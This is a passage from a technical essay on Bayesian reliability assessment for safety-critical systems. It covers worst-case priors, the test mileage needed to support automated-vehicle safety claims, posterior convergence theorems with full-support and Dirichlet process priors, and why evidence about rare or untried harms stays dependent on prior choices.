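| Least favourable prior | 0.9 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Beta(0.0114, 1) | 0.9 | 1 in 88,000 |
| 0.9 on "cannot fail", the rest uniform above 0.0001 | 0.9 | 1 in 9 million |
| Jeffreys | 0.006 | 1 in 2,002 |
| Uniform | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,002 |

The first three priors all satisfy the stated belief, but their answers differ by a factor of more than 1,000. An assessor who picked the beta curve for convenience would report a risk 12 times lower than the belief can support. The two default priors give higher risks than the "worst" case because they contradict the belief by treating such a low failure rate as very unlikely. Conservative Bayesian inference protects against assumptions an assessor adds to the stated belief, but not against errors in the belief itself.

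### Automated vehicles

Many safety claims concern a limit on p instead of its mean: "with probability c, the failure rate is below u". Every rate above u then counts equally against the claim, so the least favourable prior puts the doubtful share just above u, where a clean record is most likely. The other share stays at e. Setting the posterior probability equal to c and solving for n gives approximately

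n = ln[c(1 − t) / ((1 − c)t)] / (u − e)

Zhao and colleagues applied this reasoning to automated vehicles in 2019. The claim, to be supported at 95 per cent confidence, was that a vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, with at most 1.09 fatal events per hundred million miles. For the partial belief, they assumed an assessor who was 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the vehicle met the manufacturer's goal of a rate 100 times lower. They suggested that such confidence might come from verifying a simple safety subsystem. The vehicle would then need 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million under the classical method. With only 10 per cent prior confidence, it would need 476 million.

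The required distance depends heavily on t. At 50 per cent prior confidence, the formula gives 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure. At 95 per cent it gives zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence before the first mile. The distance grows without limit as the claimed rate u approaches the goal e, and no distance supports a claim stricter than e.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) also studied vehicles that have had fatal accidents. With one fatality on record, supporting a limit of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the least favourable one. With 43 fatalities and a limit of 8.72 per billion miles, the distances are 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion miles.

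The gap is so large because a fatality moves the worst prior's favourable share from e, where it sits for a clean record, down to the lowest rate the assessor allows, which the study sets at 10^−15 per mile. A vehicle that safe would almost never have had a fatal accident, so the accident removes nearly all the weight from the one hypothesis that supports the claim. Raising this floor to 10^−12 would reduce the required distance from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion, and with a floor of zero no distance would be enough.

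The same study considers a vehicle that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle will be no less safe there, the old miles count in full and it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than the first city required because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence there that the vehicle met the safety goal itself. For the second city, the assessor has confidence only in how it compares with the first. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the distance needed in the second, because they make it more likely that the vehicle is almost perfect in the first city, in which case it may well be less safe in the second.

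Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim, since each claim has its own and any error from using the wrong one is always towards optimism. In the 1,000-trial example, the prior that gives the highest mean has its points at 0.0001 and 0.00114. Because both points lie below 0.002, someone using this prior would conclude that p is certain to be below 0.002. The true worst-case prior for that claim, with 10 per cent of its probability just above 0.002, gives a probability of 98.4 per cent.

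### More detailed beliefs and less detailed data

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to assessors who can state the probability that p lies in each of several intervals. Its general solution covers any number of past failures and gives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands correctly. Each interval again contributes one point to the worst prior. As the assessor divides the range of p into more, smaller intervals, the result approaches that of a fully specified prior.

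One comparison in the paper shows how much a complete prior adds to a few stated probabilities. The assessor wants a 99 per cent chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. A conservative assessor assigns the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three intervals of failure probability, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, but assumes nothing about the shape within them, and needs 46,861. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The difference comes from the uniform prior's shape within the intervals, which few assessors would defend.

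Being more cautious about the prior does not make up for missing information about failures. Kizito Salako and Rabiu Muhammad show this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which considers a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. One assessor knows which kind of failure occurred, and another knows only that there was a failure. They need the same number of trials if there have been no failures, but after a single failure their results can differ without limit.

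Suppose both assessors are 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets its target, and both set a floor only on the combined probability of the two failures. If the failure was a false alarm, the better-informed assessor has to consider that a monitor which meets the target might fail only by missing dangers. The recorded false alarm rules out that monitor, so the worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no later run of successes can restore it. The assessor who does not know the type of failure cannot rule out that monitor and so reaches a more optimistic conclusion from poorer data.

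A separate floor for each kind of failure makes recovery possible, but it can still take about 10^13 further successes after a clean run of 9 × 10^11. That is roughly a thousand times as many as the less-informed assessor would require. When records are incomplete, the paper recommends calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and reporting the lowest. This is conservative because the answer from the incomplete record is a weighted average of the answers for the possible splits, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

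### A prior that nobody holds

The least favourable prior depends on the record. In the worked example, its upper point is 0.00114 after 1,000 clean trials and about 0.0002 after 10,000. A prior is supposed to describe beliefs held before the evidence, so choosing it afterwards seems to violate the method. Hardly anyone would hold this prior anyway, because it allows a system only two possible failure rates.

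Salako and Muhammad accept that nobody can decide in advance to be this sceptical. They reply that somebody could have held the worst prior before the test without contradicting the stated belief, and that this person's doubts would have been justified afterwards. The argument works if the result is read as a bound. Each prior in the set is fixed before the test and updated by Bayes' rule, and only the choice of which result to report depends on the record. So anyone who shares the partial belief will have an estimate no worse than the reported one.

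The two-point prior need not describe the system well. The assessor cannot use its posterior as the prior for the next round of testing, because the longer record will have a different worst-case prior. The assessor has to return to the original belief and repeat the calculation on all the data.

### Sets too wide for learning

If the set contains every possible prior, the assessor can't learn anything from any record. One of those priors puts all its probability on a failure rate of 0.99, so no clean record can change it. Even sets that seem small can have this problem when their priors are distributions over complicated models, a result known as Bayesian brittleness.

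With a single partial belief, that p is probably below some bound e, clean tests can lower the worst posterior mean towards e but not below it. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that p is below 0.0005. The worst posterior mean falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.000573 after 50 clean demands and 0.000504 after 1,000. It can't fall below 0.0005 because the worst prior puts the whole 99 per cent at that bound, and the stated belief doesn't rule this out. Bishop and colleagues concede that most experts would find this prior too conservative, since a real expert would expect a long enough clean record to support any claim, however strict.

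They propose that the assessor state a further belief. It could be about a much lower failure rate, but people are known to be poor at estimating such extreme probabilities. They think experts would find it easier to give some probability to "cannot fail". Suppose the assessor in the 1,000-trial example can move 50 of the 90 percentage points to p = 0. The worst mean falls from 0.00014 to 0.00008, and it continues towards zero with more clean trials. This improvement depends on the belief that p may be exactly 0, which the assessor cannot check from a clean record.

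Doubt about whether trials are independent also limits how much an assessor can learn from them. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who gives a reactor protection system a 70 per cent prior probability of being free of faults. If the assessor also gives a 10 per cent probability to positive dependence between trials, meaning that successes tend to follow successes, Salako and Zhao's formula limits the worst-case confidence to 87.5 per cent, however long the record of failure-free trials.

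The 2025 paper on collections of inference problems reports a more extreme case. If the record contains a failure and the assessor has stated beliefs about only two intervals, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, however many successes the record also contains. Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss this as excessive caution, since the result reveals a claim that the assessor's evidence cannot exclude. To avoid a result of zero, the assessor needs evidence both that the software is very reliable and that it is not perfect. Their defence of the calculation is fair, but an assessor who gets zero still needs another basis for a decision.

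### The partial belief as a prior judgement

The method reduces the prior to a few numbers, and the claim can depend mostly on those numbers. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor would need about 23,000 clean trials to become 90 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 10,000. In the worked example, the assessor assumes this confidence at the outset and then adds 1,000 trials. The vehicle studies depend far more heavily on their assumption. Starting from a uniform prior, it would take about 21 billion fatality-free miles to reach 90 per cent confidence in a rate 100 times below the human one. Assuming that confidence reduces the testing needed by 206 million miles, although testing could never have justified the assumption.

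Zhao and colleagues would base the belief on verification and simulation as well as the track record of similar systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* points to formal procedures for questioning experts, which American nuclear risk assessments have used where data were scarce. These procedures make a judgement open to inspection and less prone to known biases, but they do not identify a single correct probability. If several values remain defensible, the paper recommends recalculating the result for each.

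In the worked example, such a check is fairly reassuring. The worst mean is 0.00038 if the prior confidence is 50 per cent, and 0.00010 if it is 99 per cent. For the vehicle claim, however, raising the prior confidence from 10 to 95 per cent reduces the required distance from 476 million miles to none. A regulator can see which number is responsible and ask for the evidence behind it, whereas with a full prior, such as a beta curve, the same assumption would be hidden in the value of a parameter.

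### Keeping the interval as the belief

Conservative Bayesian inference gives one end of a range. Imprecise probability theory treats the whole range as the assessor's state of belief. In the worked example, the probability of failure on the next trial lies between 0 and 0.00014. The lower end comes from a prior with 90 per cent on "cannot fail" and 10 per cent on "always fails", because the failure-free record rules out "always fails". On this view, the assessor has no hidden best estimate inside the interval, because the evidence does not determine one.

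The partial belief can also be an interval. An assessor who says only that the prior confidence is between 80 and 95 per cent gets an upper end of 0.00018, the value for 80 per cent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* proposes future research on this kind of input, since assessors would not have to state exact probabilities for their intervals.

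Whether the interval settles the decision depends on the regulator's limit. If the regulator accepts systems with a failure probability below 1 in 5,000, every prior in the set leads to acceptance. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, some priors lead to acceptance and others to rejection. A common rule for such cases is to choose the action whose worst expected result is best. The conservative method is a special case of this rule in which the only actions are "accept" and "reject", and it would reject the system. An assessor who keeps the interval could also decline to choose and look for better evidence. More clean trials would not help, because they move the upper end of the interval toward 1 in 10,000 but never down to it. The assessor would need grounds for a stronger belief about failure rates below that limit.

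## Widening the hypotheses: what a full-support prior guarantees

Updating many priors and reporting the worst result does not help if all of them exclude the truth. An assessor can try to avoid this by widening the set of hypotheses until it leaves nothing out. Statisticians have proved theorems about when the posterior over such a set converges to the truth. Most of these theorems assume more than full support, and they describe what happens as the data grow without limit.

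### Where the posterior goes when the truth is missing

Suppose an assessor compares two hypotheses, A and B, and both are wrong. Each observation changes the log of the posterior odds of A over B by the log of the likelihood ratio. Over many independent observations, the average change approaches

KL(truth, B) − KL(truth, A)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A has the smaller divergence, its odds grow exponentially. With more hypotheses, the posterior settles on those closest to the truth in this sense, as Bengio and colleagues note for the case in which the true theory is missing.

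The closest hypothesis can still be badly wrong about a rare event. Suppose harm occurs once in a million trials and a hypothesis puts it at one in a billion. The divergence is

10^−6 × ln(10^−6/10^−9) + (1 − 10^−6) × ln[(1 − 10^−6)/(1 − 10^−9)] ≈ 0.000006

nats per trial, where a gain of one nat multiplies the likelihood by e, or about 2.7. Mistaking an even chance for 50.3 per cent costs 0.000018 nats, three times as much.

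Suppose each trial also has an ordinary outcome, such as whether a vehicle meets a red light, with a true probability of 50 per cent. Hypothesis A is right about the lights but puts harm at one in a billion. Hypothesis B is right about harm but puts the lights at 50.3 per cent. Ten million trials will contain about ten harms, whereas A predicts 0.01, and the harm data favour B by a factor of about e^59. But the lights favour A by about e^180, so nearly all the posterior goes to A. Anyone looking at the ten harms would reject A, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses in the prior with one another.

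Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give a similar example with normal distributions. If an assessor considers only normal distributions, the posterior converges to the normal distribution with the true mean and standard deviation, even if the true distribution isn't normal. That normal distribution puts about one observation in 500 million more than six standard deviations from the mean. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can put up to one in 36 there, about 14 million times as many. Owhadi and colleagues concede that even moderate amounts of data would expose so extreme a case, but a distribution with a normal-looking middle and heavier tails is harder to detect. Suppose one measurement in 100,000 comes from a normal distribution ten times as wide as the one that produces the rest. The assessor's model then understates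 the probability of a measurement beyond six standard deviations about 2,800-fold, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the first 10,000 measurements include none from the wider distribution.

If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle, as in the earlier example where the coin is fair but the assessor considers only two coins with opposite biases. The posterior's swings between the two grow with time. If one coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 90 per cent of the time, a typical lead of 1,000 heads or tails after a million tosses gives odds of 9^1000 to 1 in favour of the coin biased that way.

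A small prior weight on the fair coin would solve the problem. The fair coin's log odds against either biased coin rise by an average of 0.51 nats per toss. If its prior weight were one in a million, 28 evenly split tosses would give it more posterior weight than both rivals combined, and after 100 tosses it would almost certainly have nearly all the weight. This is the argument for widening the hypotheses. Statisticians call the advice to use a full-support prior Cromwell's rule.

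### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the first general convergence theorem in 1949. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the assessor's prior and generates independent observations. If different hypotheses give the data different distributions, the posterior will, with probability one, concentrate in every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. The posterior probability of any set of hypotheses is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, according to the assessor, equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. An infinite record determines the true distribution, because the frequency of each event approaches its probability. The posterior probability of a set must therefore converge to 1 if the set contains the true hypothesis and to 0 if it does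 not.

"With probability one" means probability under the assessor's own prior, so the theorem allows exceptions as long as that prior gives the whole set of them zero probability. Critics have pointed out that a prior with all its weight on one hypothesis meets this condition, even though its posterior is wrong whenever another hypothesis is true. Miller replies that this shows only that the prior was a poor choice. If a model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set of exceptions has zero volume. But he accepts that an assessor cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular hypothesis is an exception, and that with infinitely many parameters the set of exceptions can be very large.

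The exceptions disappear if the assessor can list the hypotheses one by one and gives each a positive weight, because none of them can then belong to a set with zero probability. The posterior then converges to whichever hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues use this argument for their harm bounds but warn that it fails for uncountable sets, such as all possible distributions of a continuous measurement. The argument would also apply to a list of all computer programs.

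How much the exceptions matter depends on what the prior represents. Freedman writes in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that Doob's result is completely satisfactory if nature selects the truth at random with known probabilities. If the truth is fixed but unknown and the prior is a convenient way to calculate, it can be necessary to identify the exceptions. A safety assessor is usually in the second situation, because nobody drew the vehicle or the AI system at random from the assessor's prior.

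### The Dirichlet process

For uncountable sets, the standard non-parametric prior is the Dirichlet process. The assessor chooses a base distribution G, which is a best guess at how the data are distributed, and a positive number c, which sets how much that guess counts. For any division of the possible outcomes into groups A1, …, Ak, the process gives the groups' probabilities a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

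cG(A1), …, cG(Ak)

With only two groups, this is a beta distribution with a = cG(A1) and b = cG(A2).

After n independent observations, the posterior is another Dirichlet process. Its weight is c + n, and its base distribution is the posterior predictive distribution:

P(next observation falls in A) = [cG(A) + number of past observations in A] / (c + n)

Suppose A is a trip delay of more than ten minutes, the base distribution gives it 20 per cent, and c is 10. If 30 of the first 90 trips had such delays, the estimate for the next trip is (2 + 30)/100, or 32 per cent. As the record grows, the initial guess of 20 per cent counts for less and the estimate approaches the true frequency, whatever the shape of the distribution of delays. If no past observation falls in A, the numerator comes entirely from the guess.

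A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is always discrete, which means that it puts all its probability on a countable set of points. The prior therefore gives zero probability to the set of all distributions with smooth density curves. Whether the prior still has full support depends on the definition of a neighbourhood.

### Three kinds of neighbourhood

Two distributions are close in the weak sense if they give nearly the same average for each of a finite list of bounded, continuous quantities. A distribution on a very fine grid can be weakly close to a smooth one. A Dirichlet process therefore has full weak support if its base distribution covers every region of possible outcomes.

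Total variation is a stricter distance, equal to the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A discrete distribution and a smooth curve are at the maximum distance of 1, because the set of points that has probability 1 under the discrete distribution has probability 0 under the curve. A Dirichlet process therefore assigns zero probability to any total-variation neighbourhood of a smooth curve with a radius below 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a smooth true distribution to a discrete hypothesis is infinite.

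Even total variation is a coarse measure for rare harms. Two distributions within 0.001 of each other may assign the same harm probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. A posterior that converges in total variation will eventually give a harm probability within any fixed distance of the truth, but to get the order of magnitude right for a one-in-a-million harm, that distance must be less than a millionth.

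### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem, published in 1965, avoids Doob's exceptions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes it as the basis for many modern results on non-parametric priors. It guarantees convergence at a particular truth if two conditions hold:

- For every positive δ, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below δ. Statisticians call this Kullback–Leibler support.
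- Some sequence of statistical tests can distinguish the truth from all the hypotheses outside the chosen neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero as the data grow.

*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) sets out the proof by comparing two totals of prior-weighted likelihood, both measured relative to the likelihood of the truth. After n observations, hypotheses with divergence below δ together contribute at least about their prior weight times e^(−nδ). The testing condition makes the total from hypotheses outside the neighbourhood fall at least as fast as e^(−nβ) for some β > 0. The support condition holds for every δ, including one smaller than β, so the outside hypotheses' share of the whole shrinks to zero as n grows.

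For weak neighbourhoods, suitable tests always exist, so Kullback–Leibler support is enough. Total-variation neighbourhoods need a further condition because of very irregular hypotheses. Suppose the truth is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and each irregular hypothesis divides that interval into a huge number of cells, with density 2 on a random half of them and 0 on the rest. The chance that all n observations fall in a given hypothesis's density-2 cells is only about 1 in 2^n, but if they do, its likelihood is 2^n times that of the truth. The two factors cancel, so these hypotheses as a group lose almost no weight, although each is at a total-variation distance of 1/2 from the truth.

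In 1999, Andrew Barron, Mark Schervish and Larry Wasserman dealt with this problem by requiring the prior to put all but an exponentially small share of its weight on hypotheses of limited complexity. The limit can rise as the record grows. Choi and Ramamoorthi also describe a condition due to Stephen Walker. However small the sets are required to be, the assessor must be able to divide the hypotheses into sets whose prior probabilities have square roots with a finite sum. Both conditions keep the prior from spreading too much weight over a large number of irregular hypotheses. A prior that excludes no hypotheses can therefore still fail by giving some of them too much weight.

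### Full-support priors that fail

Full support works well when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, Diaconis and Freedman (1990) studied a die with any fixed number of sides. They proved that if a prior puts uniformly positive weight on all reasonable sets of hypotheses, the posterior concentrates near the observed proportions, with explicit bounds that hold for every possible sequence of throws.

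With a full-support prior, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes an example from Freedman's 1963 paper, in which the observations are positive integers. The prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, but the posterior becomes certain of a different distribution because the weights of the hypotheses near the truth fall extremely fast as the hypotheses get closer to it. Other weights for the same hypotheses make the posterior converge to the truth.

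A mixture of two harmless priors can have this flaw. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that the posterior may fail to converge to the truth if the assessor mixes a well-behaved prior on the integers with a lump of probability on one distribution.

For example, suppose an assessor records how many attempts a system needs to complete each task. Each attempt actually succeeds half the time, but the assessor puts half the prior on the hypothesis that the success rate is 75 per cent. The other half is a Dirichlet process with c = 1 and a base distribution that gives k attempts a probability proportional to e^(−4^k). Because the base distribution gives every positive integer a positive probability, this prior has full support on the distributions over positive integers.

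The 75 per cent hypothesis loses about 0.29 nats per task to the truth. The Dirichlet process loses much more whenever a new number of attempts appears. The first time a task takes four attempts, the updating rule gives that outcome a probability of about e^(−252), so this half of the prior loses about 250 nats. The first task to take five attempts adds about 1,000 nats to the loss, and the first to take six adds about 4,000. A new number appears roughly each time the record doubles in length, so the total loss grows approximately with the square of the number of tasks. The posterior probability of the 75 per cent hypothesis therefore approaches 1. Under that hypothesis, about one task in a million will need more than ten attempts. The true rate is about one in a thousand, and a long record would show this plainly.

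The choice of base distribution causes the failure. If its probabilities fell only tenfold with each extra attempt, the Dirichlet process would lose a little over 100 nats in the first 1,000 tasks, compared with about 288 for the 75 per cent hypothesis. The posterior would then converge to the truth. Both versions have full support, and the assessor might regard both base distributions as rough guesses that the data will correct.

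Critics of Freedman's first construction objected that building the prior required knowing the truth. In a second paper, in 1965, he gave a more general construction. Half the prior is spread over distributions that each rule out at least one integer, and the other half is on a single wrong distribution that allows every integer. The prior can have full support, because distributions that rule out only a very rare integer can come as close as desired to any distribution. But if the true process can produce every integer, each excluded integer eventually appears and refutes the hypotheses that ruled it out. With suitable weights, the posterior then concentrates on the single wrong distribution. Freedman used this idea to prove that the pairs of true distribution and prior on the integers for which the posterior converges to the truth are negligible, in a topological sense, among all such pairs.

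### A failure with an ordinary-looking prior

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gave counterexamples they called "fairly natural". The assessor wants to find the centre, θ, of a set of measurements whose errors are symmetric but have an unknown shape. The assessor could reasonably use a bell-shaped prior for θ and a symmetrized Dirichlet process prior for the shape of the errors.

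The updating rule shows how this can fail. Measurements on a continuous scale almost never repeat exactly, and the rule gives each new value a density proportional to the density g of the base distribution. The likelihood of θ is therefore proportional to

g(x1 − θ) × g(x2 − θ) × … × g(xn − θ)

An assessor who was certain that the errors followed g would use the same likelihood. For estimating θ, the non-parametric prior therefore works like a parametric model with one fixed error shape, which the data never correct.

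Suppose g is the Cauchy density, which is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), and the true errors cluster tightly around +3 and −3. The true centre is 0, but the likelihood dips there and peaks near +2.83 and −2.83. The two peaks fit equally well on average, so the posterior keeps swinging between them, as it did between the two biased coins. Diaconis and Freedman conclude that even the Dirichlet prior can give inconsistent estimates "if used too aggressively".

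A flatter prior is not necessarily safer. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) is about predicting a measurement from a long list of yes-or-no characteristics. The prior spreads its weight over models that use the first k characteristics, for infinitely many values of k. The estimates converge to the true relationship, whatever it is, if the prior within each model is a standard normal distribution, but they usually fail to converge if that prior is flat.

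### Choosing priors that meet the conditions

Kleijn argues that Freedman's results show that full support was the wrong condition, not that Bayesian methods are unfit for large models. In his view, Schwartz had already found a better condition when Freedman published the 1965 result. The priors in the integer and location examples lack Kullback–Leibler support at the truth. For instance, a distribution that rules out an integer has infinite divergence from a truth that gives that integer any positive probability. Topological typicality is also weak evidence about the priors that a careful statistician would choose.

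Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of data spread over an interval of known width and unknown position. Any shift of the interval makes the divergence infinite, because the shifted interval excludes some values that can occur. No prior can meet Schwartz's condition in this model, yet the posterior still concentrates on the right position, because observations soon fall outside any interval in the wrong place. The Dirichlet process also lacks Kullback–Leibler support when the truth is smooth, but when an assessor uses it directly to estimate a distribution, the posterior still converges to the truth in the weak sense.

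An assessor can therefore avoid the known failures by choosing a prior for which someone has proved convergence, which answers much of the objection to non-parametric priors. One common choice replaces each point in a draw from a Dirichlet process with a narrow bell curve, so the hypotheses are smooth. But the proofs assume that the true distribution belongs to a stated class, such as sufficiently smooth densities, and usually that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. If a vehicle's software changes during testing, a prior over all possible distributions for a single trip still leaves out the true process. Diaconis and Freedman suggested studying natural priors and identifying the true distributions for which they work, instead of looking for a prior that works for all of them.

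Whether the conditions hold can also depend on differences between priors that are too small for any assessor to justify from their beliefs. Owhadi and colleagues take a prior that excludes some neighbourhood of the truth and move a tiny share of its weight, say one billionth, to hypotheses very close to the truth. The probabilities that the two priors give to any set of hypotheses then differ by at most one billionth. Yet the posterior from the altered prior converges to the truth, while the posterior from the original stays at least a fixed distance away. This supports the advice to leave no hypothesis out, but it also means that an assessor's stated probabilities, however precise, may not determine whether the posterior will converge.

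### How long convergence takes

None of these theorems gives the number of observations after which the posterior will be accurate. Bengio and colleagues don't give a rate in their version of Doob's theorem, but they note that each observation raises the log odds of the truth over any single rival by, on average, the rival's divergence from the truth. Dividing the log of the initial odds against the truth by that divergence gives a rough estimate of how many observations are needed to reach even odds.

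| Truth | Rival hypothesis | Divergence per observation (nats) | From 1,000 to 1 against the truth | From a trillion to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 90% heads | 0.51 | 14 | 54 |
| 50% success per attempt | 75% success per attempt | 0.29 | 24 | 96 |
| Harm once in a million trials | Harm once in a billion trials | 0.0000059 | 1.2 million | 4.7 million |

Making the initial odds a billion times worse only quadruples the wait, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the prior odds. The divergence has a much larger effect. In the last row, the evidence for the truth comes from the harms, since each one multiplies the truth's odds by 1,000 and every clean trial slightly favours the rival. The expected number of harms during the wait is about 1.2 with the better initial odds and 4.7 with the worse. If the harm is a catastrophe, the posterior would favour the truth too late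 to prevent the first one.

In a large hypothesis space, no fixed amount of data is enough to bring the posterior close to the truth for every possible true process. The total prior probability is one, so a prior over infinitely many separate hypotheses must give some of them arbitrarily small probabilities. Some hypotheses may also be almost indistinguishable from their rivals in ordinary data.

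For well-behaved models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. A hundred times as much data therefore gives an estimate ten times as precise. Non-parametric priors have no such general rate. Choi and Ramamoorthi had believed that convergence with independent, identically distributed data was always exponentially fast, until they found a counterexample.

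A posterior that converges can also give misleading error margins before it converges. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) studies a prior that extends the Dirichlet process. For some discrete distributions, the posterior converges to the truth, but its bias shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. A 95 per cent interval may then contain the true value much less than 95 per cent of the time, and in a small simulation this rate could be arbitrarily low. The paper proposes a correction that removes the problem. Without such a correction, an assessor with a proof of convergence for the prior and a long record could still report a narrow interval that does not contain the true value.

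## What a full-support prior leaves undecided about rare harms

When the record contains no harm, an assessor whose prior rules nothing out can still assign a harm almost any small probability, depending on the weights they chose.

### A harm missing from the record

Suppose an assessor places a Dirichlet process over the outcomes of a system's trials, with base distribution G0 and c = 1, so that the initial guess counts as much as one observation. The record holds 1,000 trials, none of which ended in a particular harm. The updating rule gives the probability of that harm on the next trial as

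G0(harm) / 1,001

If the base distribution gives the harm a probability of 1 in 100, the estimate is about 1 in 100,000. If it gives 1 in a million, the estimate is about 1 in a billion. Updating divided both prior probabilities by 1,001, so the estimates still differ by the same factor of 10,000 as before the first trial. A million clean trials would divide both by about a million and leave the ratio unchanged.

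The parametric problem has returned. For any fixed event, a Dirichlet process gives the event's probability a beta prior with a = c × G0(event), and after a clean record the estimate is proportional to a. The assessor now sets a through two choices, and both affect the result after 1,000 clean trials:

| c | Estimate if the base gives 1 in 100 | Estimate if the base gives 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
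| 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 100,100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 101 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 11 million |

When c, the weight on the prior guess, is small, the data quickly outweigh the guess, but the prior for an unseen harm is also concentrated near zero. With c = 1 and a guess of one in a hundred, the prior on the harm rate is Beta(0.01, 0.99), which puts 87 per cent of its probability on rates below one in a million. Few assessors who guessed "one in a hundred" would realise that they had also expressed this belief. After 1,000 trials without harm, the expected number of harms in the next million trials is about ten, but the chance of at least one is only 6.7 per cent.

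If the thousandth trial had ended in harm, the two estimates would have been 1.01/1,001 and 1.000001/1,001, which agree to within 1 per cent. So the data outweigh both guesses, as the theorems imply, but only after the harm has happened.

Near misses also don't affect a Dirichlet process's estimate of the probability of harm, because its estimate for an event depends only on the number of observations inside that event. If a vehicle stopped within a hand's width of a pedestrian on 50 of its 1,000 trips, the estimated probability of a collision would be the same as if all the trips had been uneventful. In the smoothed version of the process, a near miss can raise the estimate by an amount that depends on the width and shape of the bell curves.

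### Harms worse than any on record

Dependence on the prior grows when the assessor asks about harms more severe than any seen so far. Suppose each trial causes some loss, and the largest loss in 1,000 trials is below 20 units. One assessor chooses a base distribution in which the probability of a loss above x is 10^(−x/5). Another chooses one in which that probability is 1/x² for x above 1. Both put the probability of a loss above 10 at one in a hundred, but they disagree about larger losses.

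The second base distribution assigns 25 times as much probability as the first to losses above 20, 4 million times as much to losses above 50, and 10^16 times as much to losses above 100. With c = 1, the first assessor puts the chance that the next loss exceeds 100 at 1 in 10^23, and the second puts it at 1 in 10 million. Further trials with losses below 100 leave the ratio between these two chances unchanged.

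In a parametric analysis that applied the 1/x² formula to all losses, an assessor would expect 2.5 losses above 20 in 1,000 trials, and a record with none would count modestly against the formula. The Dirichlet process does not assume that one formula describes both ordinary and extreme losses. This protects the assessor from a wrong formula but also prevents common losses from providing evidence about extreme ones. The estimate for extreme losses therefore depends on the tail of the base distribution, which is probably the part of the initial guess that the assessor thought about least.

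### Actions nobody has tried

Sometimes no amount of the available kind of data can distinguish a theory on which a system is safe from one on which it is not. Suppose a vehicle has made all its trips above freezing, and an assessor considers two theories that make identical predictions for such trips. Under one theory the vehicle is also safe on ice, while under the other it crashes on half of its icy trips. The vehicle's record so far cannot change the odds between them.

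An assessor who gave the dangerous theory a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 will put the chance of a crash on the first icy trip at 1 in 2,000, whether the record contains ten trips or ten billion. Someone who started at 1 in 10 will put it at 1 in 20. A full-support prior gives both theories positive probability but no reason to prefer either. The convergence theorems don't apply to this choice, because Doob's requires different hypotheses to give the data different distributions, and these two theories give the same distribution for trips above freezing. The posterior can converge to that distribution without settling what happens on ice.

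Trips on icy roads would distinguish the theories. Each safe trip halves the odds of the dangerous theory, so ten would lower its probability from one in a thousand to about one in a million. But if the dangerous theory is true, the vehicle has a 99.9 per cent chance of crashing during those ten trips. By the assessor's probabilities, the test therefore carries a crash risk of about one in a thousand, almost as large as the probability it was meant to eliminate. The same holds whenever the harm is the only outcome that can distinguish the theories.

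Engineers can often do better, because theories usually differ about more than the final harm. If the dangerous theory implies poor grip, an engineer can measure stopping distances on ice at walking pace, or test icy trips on a closed track without endangering anyone else. The assessor must then judge whether the results apply to the road, since a theory that the vehicle is safe on the track but dangerous on the road fits the track results as well as a theory that it is safe on both. Knowledge of tyres and ice may justify giving the first theory very little weight. The assessor may have no comparable knowledge about an irreversible action that nobody can rehearse on a small scale.

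### Bayesian brittleness

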